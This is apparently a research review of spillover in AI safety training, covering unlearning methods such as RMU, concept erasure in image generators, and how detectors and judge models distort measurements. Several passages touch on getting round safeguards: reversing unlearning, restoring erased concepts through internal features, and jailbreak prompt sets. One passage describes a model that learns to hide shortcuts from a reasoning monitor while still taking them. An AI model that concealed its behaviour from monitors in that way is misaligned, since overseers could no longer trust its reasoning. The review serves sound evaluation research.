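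Links can also form in a chain. The team added documents about a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training the model only on the rubber-duck style then made it recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky. If ordinary training text connects theft with violence, and violence with hate speech, a model could also link theft with hate speech. Hahm and colleagues have not tested whether their results extend to realistic training text. In a much simpler artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that more exposure to misaligned examples before alignment training made later misalignment spread further on a difficult task.

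In one experiment, the researchers used unlearning to suppress the untargeted behaviour before the final training, and it then stayed at 0% for all three characters. The models still learned the targeted behaviour, so suppressing one of two linked behaviours did not stop the other from appearing. But the final training included 1,000 examples of the targeted behaviour, which could have reversed any spillover. To detect spillover from suppression, the researchers would need to start with a model that already showed both behaviours, suppress one and measure the other before any further training.

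## Removing knowledge and measuring loss at increasing semantic distance

Most of the language-model experiments so far changed which questions a model refuses. Developers may also want to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, so that users who get past its refusals still can't obtain it. Making a model more likely to refuse questions about anthrax may also make it refuse questions about nerve gas. If its knowledge of anthrax is removed instead, the spillover may be mistakes about vaccines, because both subjects depend on the same basic biology.

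### Lost knowledge and lost willingness

A model that refuses to answer can score as if it lacked the knowledge. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to forget 200 public figures, then tested what the models still knew about other subjects. Versions that learned to refuse questions about these people scored lower on other subjects, mainly on tests that asked direct questions. Ye and colleagues attribute this drop to over-refusal. These models probably still had the knowledge but refused to answer. Multiple-choice tests reduce this problem because the model only has to pick a letter.

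Some loss of harmless knowledge may be unavoidable. *RippleBench* cites an argument that a model can rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless facts it still knows. Removing the capability permanently would therefore require removing some of those facts too. Over-refusal is avoidable in principle, because a model can refuse a harmful request and still answer a similar harmless one.

### How RMU works

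Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. RMU trains a model on hazardous text and ordinary text, and looks only at the activations in one chosen layer. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\|h(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|^2$$

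Here $h$ is the activation in the model during training, $h_0$ is the activation in the original model, and $u$ is a random vector of length 1. The first term pushes the activation for hazardous text $x_f$ towards $u$ scaled to length $c$. The second term penalises any change in the activation for ordinary text $x_r$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of that penalty. Training changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. For hazardous text, the later layers then receive an activation that has little to do with the content, so they can't use it to find the answer.

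The later layers may still contain the facts, which would make RMU easy to reverse. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) cites earlier work in which further training, or removing certain directions from the activations, largely undid RMU's effect.

Neither term covers harmless text that resembles the hazardous text, such as an article on flu vaccines. The second term protects such an article only if the ordinary text includes something similar. In the earlier calculations for weight edits, concepts that overlapped more with the target moved further, so RMU should do the most damage to harmless biology. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* showed that RMU's effects extend to harmful questions outside its training examples.

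### Measuring the loss as a curve

Most unlearning tests produce two scores, one for the knowledge the model should forget and one for general knowledge, often measured with MMLU. Researchers had previously scored eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B this way and found little loss of general knowledge. *RippleBench* tested the same unlearned models on subjects that fall between the knowledge to be forgotten and general knowledge.

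The researchers used a language model to name the topic of each of WMDP's 1,273 questions related to bioweapons, which gave 584 seed topics. They then computed an embedding for every article in English Wikipedia and ranked the 1,000 articles closest to each seed. Claude Sonnet 4 extracted facts from each of these articles and turned them into five multiple-choice questions, for a total of 352,961 questions. For the seed topic influenza B virus, the first ten articles include one on influenza A. Rhinovirus appears between ranks 50 and 100, and herd immunity between 250 and 500. Beyond rank 500, the articles are essentially unrelated to the seed, such as one on the database software Berkeley DB.

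If $A_0(c)$ is the original model's accuracy on article $c$ and $A_1(c)$ is its accuracy after unlearning, the ripple effect at distance $d$ is the average loss over all articles at that distance:

$$R(d) = \text{mean}_{\,c\,:\,\text{distance}(c)=d}\;\big[A_0(c) - A_1(c)\big]$$

All eight methods lost the most accuracy near the target. The paper plots the accuracy curves and describes how they differ, but does not tabulate them. At rank 1, GradDiff and TAR lowered accuracy by more than 25% relative to the original model. GradDiff raises the model's loss on hazardous text while lowering it on ordinary text, and TAR also trains the model to resist attempts to restore the knowledge. RR (called Circuit Breaker earlier) and PB&J, which projects activations, caused more moderate drops. In the middle of the range, past rank 50, accuracy had generally recovered, but some loss was still visible. At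 the far end, RR and PB&J were close to the original model, while GradDiff and TAR remained well below it. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that knows nothing about the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance.

Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on questions from even the closest Wikipedia articles. *RippleBench* interprets this as a sign that the methods suppress particular wordings rather than whole concepts. But the Wikipedia questions test ordinary facts about subjects such as anthrax, which a good method should preserve. The closest article is also not always close in meaning. For the herbicide Agent Orange, it is about an album.

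### Whether the loss returns to zero

The far end of the curve helps separate two of the explanations for spillover. General degradation should lower accuracy by a similar amount at every distance, while overlap between concepts should matter less as distance grows. Suppose a method lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points next to the target and by 12 points at rank 900. If the articles at rank 900 are unrelated to the target, about 12 of the 30 points come from general degradation and the other 18 from overlap.

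By this reasoning, RR and PB&J caused mostly overlap damage, while GradDiff and TAR also caused general degradation. STEREO differed from the other image-erasure methods in the same way, by adding general degradation.

However, some of the loss at the far end of these curves may be damage to articles that are close to a different seed. Each model unlearned the bioweapons material as a whole, but *RippleBench* measures distance from one seed at a time. An article on Ebola might rank 900th for Agent Orange and third for another seed, and its loss then counts at both distances. Each question appears at nearly eight ranks on average. Counting each article only at its smallest distance from any seed would remove this problem. The researchers considered this but chose the simpler average. The flaw can't have created the recovery seen with RR and PB&J, but it could have inflated the remaining loss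 with GradDiff and TAR.

The ranks also become less meaningful for distant articles. When paid online workers checked the ranking, they agreed with it 85–97% of the time if one article was among the ten closest and the other was distant, but only at chance level if both were distant. A flat stretch beyond rank 250 might therefore mean only that the ranks there no longer measure distance.

Another problem is that 44% of the correct answers are option C and only 10% are option A. *RippleBench* argues that this doesn't affect the losses, because the original and unlearned models answer the same questions. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change the model's preference for particular letters. A badly damaged model would score 44% if it always chose C but 10% if it always chose A, even though it would know equally little in both cases.

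The curves also can't show whether all harms share a component, because nearly all the Wikipedia questions are harmless. To test for one, researchers would need hazardous and harmless questions that are equally far from biology. They could use WMDP's cybersecurity questions as the hazardous set and questions about ordinary software as the harmless set. If unlearning bioweapons lowered accuracy much more on the cybersecurity questions than on the software questions, overlap in subject with biology would probably not be the cause.

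### Differences between methods and between models

*RippleBench* repeated some of the tests on Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B. The curves for ELM were nearly identical in all four models, and the researchers conclude that the ripple effect depends on the method rather than the model. The evidence for RMU is thinner because the additional runs they list for it cover only Zephyr. Zephyr is a further-trained version of Mistral, so the tests cover only three independent models. All of them learned from large collections of web text and may have organised their knowledge of biology in much the same way. If so, we would expect similar curves even if the ripple effect depends heavily on how a model organises knowledge.

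The strength of the unlearning also differs between methods. Those that removed more near the target generally caused more damage further away. Ye and colleagues correct for this by dividing the accuracy lost on knowledge the model should keep by the accuracy lost on the target:

$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

A cost of 0.5 means that the model loses half a point of other knowledge for every point it forgets.

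| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (makes target text less likely) | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO (the same, with a force that fades) | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Training to refuse | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| DPO, preferring refusals | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| AltPO, preferring invented answers | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| DPO, preferring invented facts | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Training on invented passages | 1.30 | 1.60 |

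In Llama, collateral damage varies nearly fivefold across methods. For any one method, it differs between the two models by a factor of up to 1.6. The choice of method therefore matters more than the choice between these two models, as *RippleBench* also found.

Part of the gap between methods comes from contradictions among the invented passages rather than from how the model organises its knowledge. For example, different passages gave Stephen King different birthplaces. For nearly half of the pairs of invented passages, the gradients had a negative cosine similarity, so training on one partly undid the other, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages. Ye and colleagues suggest that these conflicts disturb the weights more than necessary, and they report that removing the contradictions reduced the side effects. Training on invented facts also made the models fabricate more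 answers on unrelated subjects. This spillover to distant subjects is a change in how the models answer rather than a loss of particular facts.

### Changing the entanglement itself

Testing whether entanglement causes collateral damage requires varying the entanglement while keeping the data and the unlearning method fixed. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) did this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, using six small language models, each with 254 million parameters and trained on English Wikipedia. The unlearning target was biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text. Medicine, chemistry and earth science formed an adjacent group, and subjects such as history, geography and culture formed the retain set.

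The researchers controlled entanglement with a training procedure called selective gradient masking. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Training on biology articles could change only these components. For a random 10% of the other articles, the procedure switched the biology components off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining 90% trained the whole network as usual. The researchers trained one model without masking and the others with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps.

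The team then measured how far apart biology and the other subjects were inside each model. They averaged the final-layer activations for each sampled text, scaled each average to length 1, and compared the biology texts with the rest. One of their three measures compares the spread within each group with the gap between the groups. By all three measures, biology moved further from the other subjects as masking increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models fall into two clusters rather than six evenly spaced levels.

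Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage after the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology text. This rise multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

| Unlearning method | Damage to retained subjects in the least entangled models |
|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower than in the most entangled model |
| RMU | About 4 times lower |
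| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges |

Weight divergence may have given a weaker result because its damage is less targeted than that of the other two methods. It never uses the biology text, and instead trains on the retained subjects while pushing all the weights away from their original values. The position of biology inside the model should therefore matter less. RMU showed a fourfold difference, but between very small losses, about a hundredth the size of those from weight divergence. The model with 20% masking also broke the expected order, doing about as well under RMU as the least entangled models.

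This is the most direct evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage, including to distant subjects. History and geography have little to do with biology, so a loss there would normally look like general degradation. But with gradient ascent, about three-quarters of that loss disappeared when the team trained the model to keep biology separate. An unlearning method can therefore damage distant subjects partly through representations they share with the target.

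The adjacent subjects showed the same fourfold difference under gradient ascent, although no unlearning method trained on them. For weight divergence, the order was as expected, but the error ranges again overlapped. RMU showed no clear order.

Masking changed other things besides entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. Retained and adjacent subjects also moved apart, though only a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retained subjects did. The models differed in how well they predicted text before any unlearning, so the team measured each model's losses from its own starting point. Masking also concentrates biology in a small set of weights, as it was designed to. Knowledge in a few weights may be easier to remove cleanly whatever its activations look like, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of entanglement. A useful control would be to reserve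 the same number of weights for another subject, such as sport, and then unlearn biology. If biology became just as easy to remove, the cause would be masking in general rather than the separation of biology.

The result also doesn't contradict the matching curves in *RippleBench*. Ordinary models may have similar levels of entanglement, in which case switching between them would reveal little about the effect of entanglement. The size of that effect in models hundreds of times bigger is still unknown.

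### Forgetting a single claim

Unlearning a fact in one wording can also leave a model able to recall it in another. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, took 438 claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. They wrote two sets of questions about each claim, with different wording in each set, then trained models to forget one set and tested them on both. For the computer science claims, gradient difference (GradDiff) cut OLMo 3 7B's accuracy from 94% to 58% on the set used for unlearning, but only from 89% to 88% on the other set.

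The true/false results suggest that some of this forgetting was shallow. After training on the first set, the model got 67% of that set's true/false questions wrong and none of the second set's. In Paul and colleagues' printed sample, the first statement about a claim is true and the second is false. If they put the first statements in the first set and the second statements in the second, a model that had learned to answer "false" would produce this pattern without forgetting any claims.

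In one case, forgetting did spread to the second set, but the model also lost general knowledge. After NPO with a retain set, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the medical questions fell from 72% to 27% in the set it trained on and from 56% to 15% in the second set. Its MMLU score fell from 65% to 47%, but its accuracy on the retain questions rose, so checking only those questions would have missed the damage.

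For some papers, training on one set caused errors on both. This pattern was consistent across three algorithms and both training sets, and Paul and colleagues conclude that susceptibility depends on the paper rather than the algorithm. The affected papers generally had fewer citations. The researchers suggest that the model learned these claims from fewer texts, so its knowledge of them was easier to disturb. Oboes and bell cotes, which were also weakly learned, were similarly easy to disturb in the image experiments.

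The number of questions per paper could also explain this. Nine of the ten papers with the most errors were in the top fifth for number of questions. If a model got one question in ten wrong regardless of the unlearning, a paper with 19 questions in a set would have an 86% chance of at least one error, compared with 34% for a paper with four. Comparing error rates instead of counting papers with any error would show whether citations still matter. Either way, this spillover is between two wordings of the same claim, so it is weak evidence about distant subjects.

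### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

A benchmark can also keep the subject fixed and vary only whether its use is harmful. Kale and Harris built 2,583 pairs of examples covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. Each pair has a harmful answer and a harmless one about the same concept. They trained four models on both kinds of answer and then applied four unlearning methods to remove the harmful ones. A judge model scored the results for harmfulness and helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the difference between the two scores measures how well the model separates the two uses. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

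| Model | Harmfulness on harmful questions | Helpfulness on harmless questions | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL (makes harmful words less likely) | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained to refuse instead | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
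| Trained only on harmless answers | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

RMU lowered harmfulness by 0.44 and helpfulness by only 0.07, so the model could still use most concepts in harmless contexts. Gradient ascent lowered harmfulness slightly more, but it also removed nearly two-thirds of the helpfulness. No method came close to matching the model that had never seen the harmful answers.

RMU's result seems to favour a harm signal, because unlearning that spread purely by subject should have reduced the harmful and harmless uses of a concept together. But there are two other possible explanations. The retain set contained the harmless answers on which Kale and Harris based their test questions, so training protected those answers directly. The two kinds of answer may also differ in style, because GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful ones and GPT-5 the harmless ones. A method could separate them by style without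 representing harm. Testing harmless uses that were missing from the retain set, with the same model writing both kinds of answer, would address both problems.

Which concepts a model separated well depended more on the model than on the unlearning method. Automation was among the three worst concepts for all four methods in Llama, but among the three best for three of the four methods in Qwen 2.5 3B. The methods differed mainly in their overall level of separation. This is compatible with the matching curves in *RippleBench*, which average over 584 seed topics. The method may determine how much damage unlearning does and how quickly the damage fades with distance, while the model may determine which concepts are damaged most.

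## When the detector creates the appearance of spillover

Most of the experiments on images and refusals used a detector to classify outputs as harmful or not. Comparing the results before and after suppression cancels out the detector's errors only if they are equally common in both. But suppression changes what the outputs look like, so it can also change how often the detector is wrong.

Suppose an image generator makes 1,000 images from prompts about violence, and 300 of them are violent. The detector catches 80% of those 300. It also wrongly flags 15% of the other 700 because they show bare skin. A developer then erases nudity from the generator, so the people in the images wear more clothes and the rate of false flags falls to 3%. The amount of violence stays the same.

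| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violent images flagged | 240 | 240 |
| Other images flagged | 105 | 21 |
| All flags | 345 | 261 |

The total falls by 24%, which looks like spillover from nudity to violence.

Researchers can correct for errors of a known size. Let $p$ be the true share of violent images, $s$ the share of violent images that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of other images that it wrongly flags. The share of all images that it flags is then

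$$F = sp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{F-f}{s-f}$$

Before the edit, this gives (0.345 − 0.15)/(0.80 − 0.15) = 0.30, which is right. But if the researchers reuse the same error rates after the edit, they get 0.17, and the correction increases the false drop from 24% to 43%. They need to measure the error rates again on the edited model's images. With $f$ at 0.03, the formula gives 0.30 again.

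The same kind of error can hide real spillover. If erasing nudity had raised the number of violent images from 300 to 400, the detector would have flagged 338 images, slightly fewer than it flagged before the erasure.

### What NudeNet misses and what it wrongly flags

NudeNet, a common detector in nudity experiments, looks for exposed body parts. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested it on equal numbers of nude images and similar images without nudity. On images from Stable Diffusion, it was right 78% of the time. Nearly everything it flagged contained nudity, but it found only 57% of the nude images.

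The team then chose 300 images with easily recognisable nudity from each of three sources, and counted an image as detected if NudeNet marked at least one exposed part. NudeNet detected 73% of the generated images, 68% of those from its own dataset, and 58% of those from the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. The paper's discussion gives the range as 68–73%, which leaves out the 58% result.

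Misses like these lower every count, but they create a false change only if the miss rate changes. For instance, an edit might make nude images look more like paintings. If NudeNet then found 40% of them instead of 57%, its count would fall by 30% even if the model produced just as many nude images.

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) encountered the opposite error in *TEA*. Their method retrains a generator's text encoders until prompts that mention nudity produce embeddings like those of prompts about clothed people. They applied it to FLUX and scored the same images with both NudeNet and LlavaGuard, a model that rates the whole image against a safety policy. All three prompt sets were designed to get nudity past a generator's safeguards.

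| Prompt set | NudeNet: before | NudeNet: after | LlavaGuard: before | LlavaGuard: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.90% | 12.20% | 11.50% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% | 48.10% | 46.84% | 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% | 13.22% | 20.66% | 0.83% |

On the MMA prompts, NudeNet flagged nearly six times as many of the unedited model's images as LlavaGuard did. The team looked at images that NudeNet still flagged after erasure and found clothed people with visible shoulders, midriffs or upper chests. They didn't report human labels for the whole set, and LlavaGuard may have missed some nudity, so the table measures disagreement between the detectors rather than NudeNet's error rate. But the choice of detector affects the result. On Ring-A-Bell, the edit reduced nudity by a third when measured with NudeNet and by two-thirds when measured with LlavaGuard.

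The two audits seem to conflict, probably because they used different kinds of images. Liu and colleagues tested NudeNet on harmless images made from ordinary prompts such as "a girl playing by the lake", and it wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of them. Farashah and colleagues used prompts that push a model towards nudity, and an edited model may respond to these with clothed people who still show a lot of skin. The 15% in the invented example would be far too high for the first kind of image but perhaps too low for the second. An error rate measured on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to how often NudeNet is wrong about an edited model's images.

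### Pictures that lose their subject

A detector that looks for body parts also counts an image as safe if the image contains no body. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses a judge model that labels each image as safe, a partial violation, a full violation or not relevant. For nudity, "not relevant" means that the image shows no human figure.

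This label changes the result for RECE, the erasure method that Gong and colleagues introduced. On the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, NudeNet flagged 50 images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 7 after RECE. The number of images showing no person rose from 3 to 36, so missing people could account for up to 33 of the 43 flags that disappeared.

Kil, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ASCG*, report the same share of images without people, but largely the same team wrote both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation. Studies using other detectors provide better support. Liu and colleagues used an object detector and found no person in up to 38.6% of images after a different method had erased nudity. Farashah and colleagues found no face in 26–34% of the images from a model edited with ESD when it was prompted for erased celebrities, and a celebrity classifier counts all of those images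 as successful erasures.

In extreme cases, the image turns into noise, which NudeNet labels safe. But most images without the right subject may be coherent pictures of something else. The researchers who developed the four-label judge tested their own method under added noise and inspected every image the judge had labelled not relevant. All of them were coherent.

An edit that removes people from images would also reduce the number of violent images. Suppose that 1,000 images all show people, that 300 of them are violent, and that an edit removes the people from 40% of the images at random. Only 180 violent images remain, a drop of 40%. But 600 images still show people, so the rate of violence among those is still 30%. Reporting the rate among images with people alongside the rate among all images would reveal the problem here. If the edit removed people more often from violent scenes,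 which often contain several people, both rates would fall and the problem would be harder to spot.

### One detector for six harms

Q16, another common detector, is built on CLIP, a model that embeds images and texts in the same space. Q16 compares an image's embedding with learned descriptions of acceptable and inappropriate content, then assigns the image a single label, acceptable or inappropriate. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses Q16 for all six I2P categories other than sexual content.

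Using one detector for every category can make the rates for unrelated categories rise or fall together. A "violence rate" from Q16 is the share of images from violence prompts that it flags as inappropriate for any reason. Suppose gloomy lighting alone triggers the flag in 10% of the images in each category. An edit that brightens every picture would then lower all six rates by 10 percentage points. The results would look as if the six harms shared an internal component, even though the edit changed only the lighting.

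Bare skin may be a weaker example of such a cue than it seems. In the test by Liu and colleagues, Q16 flagged only 5.8% of the nude images that Stable Diffusion generated. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reported low Q16 rates for violence and self-harm after training against nudity, but if Q16 rarely reacts to nudity, clothing the people in the images wouldn't have lowered those rates much. However, the nude images in the test came from simple prompts about everyday scenes, and Q16 may react differently to the darker images that I2P prompts produce. Changes in lighting, blood, facial expressions or the number of people could also have lowered the rates.

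Q16 and the four-label judge can even give conflicting results on whether an edit helped. In each row below, the researchers used 60 prompts to score the category that the edit targeted. SLD-Max is the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image away from unsafe content during generation. SAFREE removes the harmful part of the prompt's embedding.

| Edit and category | Q16: flagged before | Q16: flagged after | Judge: safe or partial before | Judge: safe or partial after |
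|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE, shocking images | 87% | 18% | 15% | 82% |
| UCE, hate | 63% | 43% | 25% | 25% |
| RECE, illegal activity | 70% | 37% | 32% | 13% |
| SLD-Max, self-harm | 82% | 13% | 43% | 5% |

Both detectors show that SAFREE worked on shocking images. For self-harm, Q16 suggests that SLD-Max removed most of the harmful content, but the judge rated only 5% of the images as both relevant and free of a full violation. Some of this disagreement probably comes from images that lost their subject, which the judge doesn't count as safe and Q16 has no label for.

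The judge makes mistakes too. Twenty people labelled images in eight categories, and the researchers compared the judge's answers with the majority label for 328 images. If safe and partial count as one label, the judge agreed with people 83% of the time. Agreement was 93% for sexual content. It was lowest, at 70%, for harassment, which is the hardest harm to see in a picture. The judge labelled 85 images as full violations, including 32 of the 34 that people labelled that way. The other 53 were false positives.

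An unstable baseline can also create or hide an effect. The two papers that use this judge both report full nudity in 49.4% of Ring-A-Bell images after UCE. For the unedited model, Kil and colleagues report 74.7% and the other paper reports 50.6%. UCE therefore appears to cut nudity by about a third with the first baseline and hardly at all with the second. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the unedited model's rate of safe or partial images had a standard deviation of only 3 points across three runs. The papers may have used different generation settings.

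### What stays inside the model

Even a perfect image detector can't show whether an edit removed a concept or only stopped the prompt from activating it. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, examined the internals of edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. For concepts that an edited model no longer drew, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as the same scene with a cat or a dog. They then used sparse autoencoders, trained on the original model's activations, to find features that responded less to the concept after erasure.

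Next, they added a few dozen of those features to the edited model's activations, using values from the original model. They didn't change the prompt or the weights. Nudity returned in 48–77% of images across five erasure methods. When they gave the same values to random features instead, it returned in 0–6%. Bicycles returned in at least 81% of images with every method tested, but Monet's style never returned.

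These rates are somewhat inflated, because the team tried two rules for choosing layers and reported whichever did better on the test images. They also used a detector to check whether the concept had returned, and some of the images it accepted showed only a suitable texture or part of an object. Shi and colleagues caution that the added features carry information from the original model, so the edited model may have drawn nudity using that information rather than anything it had kept. The experiment does show that the edited model could still turn those features into a picture.

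If an edit only breaks the link between the word "nude" and the features for nudity, it may not change any component that nudity shares with violence, which would make spillover to violence less likely. A nudity count of zero is therefore weak evidence that the edit changed a shared component.

The same tools could test for spillover without an image detector. For each feature, Shi and colleagues compared the response to the concept in the original model, $\mu_N$, with the response in the edited model, $\mu_E$. When both have the same sign, the persistence of the feature is roughly

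$$R = \frac{|\mu_E|}{|\mu_N|}$$

with a maximum of 1. A response that falls from 2.0 to 0.5 has a persistence of 0.25. The team calculated this only for the concepts they had erased, but researchers could erase nudity and calculate it for violence. If violence flags fell sharply while the violence features kept a persistence near 1, the cause would more likely be the detector, or damage later in the network, than a shared component.

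### Errors in scoring text

The simplest test for refusal searches a reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". It counts an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal, and it misses refusals worded unusually. Suppression can change how often each error occurs. The pruned Qwen models, for example, often apologised and then answered. Models tend to use the same stock phrases whatever the harm, so a change in phrasing can shift the measured refusal rate in every category at once, much as a change in lighting could with Q16.

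A judge model reads the whole reply, so it can distinguish an apology from a refusal. But if researchers ask it only whether the reply is harmful, nonsense will count as safe. They could also ask whether the reply is coherent and whether it addresses the request, which would serve the same purpose as the "not relevant" label for images. A judge's verdict may also depend on the request instead of the reply. Researchers could test for this by showing it harmful requests with harmless replies, and harmless requests with harmful replies.

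Perplexity needs no judge, but it measures only how well the model predicts one text, and a change in the probability of the first word can affect it greatly. Suppose a harmful answer has ten tokens and a perplexity of 2, and suppression lowers the probability of the opening word, "Here", from 0.5 to one in a million. Even if every other probability stays the same, perplexity rises to 7.4. For a 100-token answer with the same initial perplexity, it would rise only to 2.3. If harmful answers on unrelated subjects all begin with "Here", suppressing that opening raises perplexity for all of them, especially the short ones. Leaving the first few tokens out of the calculation would show whether anything else had changed.

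Training can also hide a behaviour from the detector without removing it. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but still take them. A detector that reads only the reasoning would then report fewer shortcuts, even if the model took more.

Training against hate speech might teach a model to avoid slurs but not insinuations. A detector that relies on slurs would then flag less hate speech and less harassment, although readers might find the replies just as hostile.

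### Floors and ceilings

Even an accurate detector can give a misleading comparison if the categories start at different rates. The four-label judge scored 60 images per I2P category from the unedited FLUX and labelled 31 of the violence images full violations, but only 3 of the sexual ones. Erasing nudity could therefore lower the violence count by up to 31, while erasing violence could lower the sexual count by at most 3. Spillover could then appear to run in only one direction because of the starting rates alone.

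Rates near 100% cause the same problem. For a set of metaphorical prompts about violence, the judge found full violations in all 100 images from Stable Diffusion 3 and in all 100 after UCE. The edit may have done nothing, or it may have weakened the violence in many images without bringing any below the judge's threshold.

Researchers can avoid much of this by choosing prompts for which the unedited model produces harmful output about half the time, at similar rates in every category. A graded score would also detect changes that a yes-or-no label misses.

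### An experiment that could separate the explanations

An experiment on an image generator could use five harms, such as nudity, violence, hate symbols, drug use and self-harm. Each harm needs its own prompts, and no prompt should involve more than one harm. For example, a prompt for a nude woman after a knife attack belongs in neither the nudity set nor the violence set, because erasing either harm would change the image directly.

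The experimenters would then erase each harm in turn and score all five. They would also need harmless controls that are as far from each target in the model's activations as the other harms are. If the target is nudity, for example, the control for violence might be a crowded market that is as far from nudity as violence is. The market scenes should include about as many people as the violent scenes, and the unedited model should draw both successfully about as often. Otherwise, an edit that removes people from images, or a difference in starting rates, could look like an effect specific to harm.

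Random edits would show how much change comes from disturbing the model at all. They should move the activations as far, on average, as the real edit does. The random features used by Shi and colleagues are a good example, because they were given the same values as the selected features. But a random edit can disturb the model less than a targeted edit of the same size if it falls on features the model rarely uses, so experimenters should also erase a harmless concept, such as umbrellas.

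Researchers should repeat every edit at several strengths, because the results can change greatly with strength. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* removed the usual limit on Safe Latent Diffusion's correction and increased its strength from 5 to 500. In the four settings tested, the share of safe or partial images peaked at strengths of 50 to 100. At 500, between 33% and 85% of the images no longer showed a person. If violence falls only at strengths well beyond those needed to remove nudity, general degradation is the most likely cause. If the two fall together from the weakest edit onwards, a shared component or a specific overlap is more plausible.

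Two detectors that work in different ways should score every image. NudeNet detects body parts while LlavaGuard classifies the whole scene, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Agreement between Q16 and another CLIP-based classifier would be weaker evidence, because both depend on the same embeddings.

People should then label separate samples of each model's flagged and unflagged images, without knowing which model made them. In the invented example, they would find violence in 70% of the flagged images before the edit and 92% afterwards. Among the unflagged images, the figure would fall from 9% to 8%. Multiplying these shares by the number of images in each group gives 300 violent images both times. The rise from 70% to 92% also shows that the flags that disappeared were mostly false.

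The sample must be large enough to detect a modest effect. With 60 images per category and a true rate of 30% in both models, chance can produce a difference of 16 percentage points between them. Reliably detecting a drop from 30% to 25% takes about 1,250 images from each model. Using the same prompts and random seeds for both models should reduce that number.

| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
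| Flags fall, but human labels do not | Measurement error |
| Distant harms fall, while harmless subjects at the same distance do not | Component shared by harms |
| Nearby harms and nearby harmless subjects fall, while distant ones do not | Overlap between particular concepts |
| Everything falls, mostly at high strengths, and random edits have a similar effect | General degradation |

The same design would work for language models, with a search for refusal phrases and a judge model as the two detectors. A harmless reply to a harmful request could be a refusal, a misunderstanding or nonsense, so the human readers should record which it is.

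### Effects that detector error cannot explain

Some results don't depend on a harm detector. Wybitul and colleagues measured collateral damage as a rise in the loss on ordinary text, so no classifier could have produced the larger losses in their more entangled models. Multiple-choice tests are scored against an answer key, although a damaged model's tendency to pick one letter can still distort the score. Human annotators confirmed Kim and colleagues' finding that models edited to remove nudity often failed to draw a person.

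The size of an effect can also rule out some errors. If the model produces as many harmful images as before and the detector misses no more of them, the number of flags can fall by at most the number of false flags at the start. In the invented example, that limit is 105 of the 345 flags, or 30%, so a fall of 60% must include a real change or new misses. The limit is higher when more of the flags are false. The four-label judge classed 85 images as full violations and people agreed on only 32, so the loss of false flags alone could have caused a fall of up to 62%.

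By this reasoning, some of the spillover between refusals is too large to dismiss as judge error. After Mushtaq and colleagues removed Mistral's refusals about physical safety, its cybersecurity refusals fell from 67% to 10%. If the true rate hadn't changed, the judge must have misread an average of at least 28% of replies across the two tests, overcounting refusals before the removal and undercounting them after. A few misread replies could much more easily explain the fall in Mistral's toxicity score from 100% to 96.5%.

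Comparisons with random edits also help, since a detector's general faults should affect the results of targeted and random edits alike. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for one harm, harmful answers in other categories fell, but pruning random weights had no such effect. Detector error could explain this only if targeted pruning, unlike random pruning, changed the style of the answers in a way that made the judge misclassify them. That is possible, since the pruned models apologised more. Human readers who didn't know which model wrote each answer could check directly whether the judge was wrong. The Q16 results in *SafeDiffusion-R1* are more vulnerable to detector error, because they rely on one generic detector and have no control edit.
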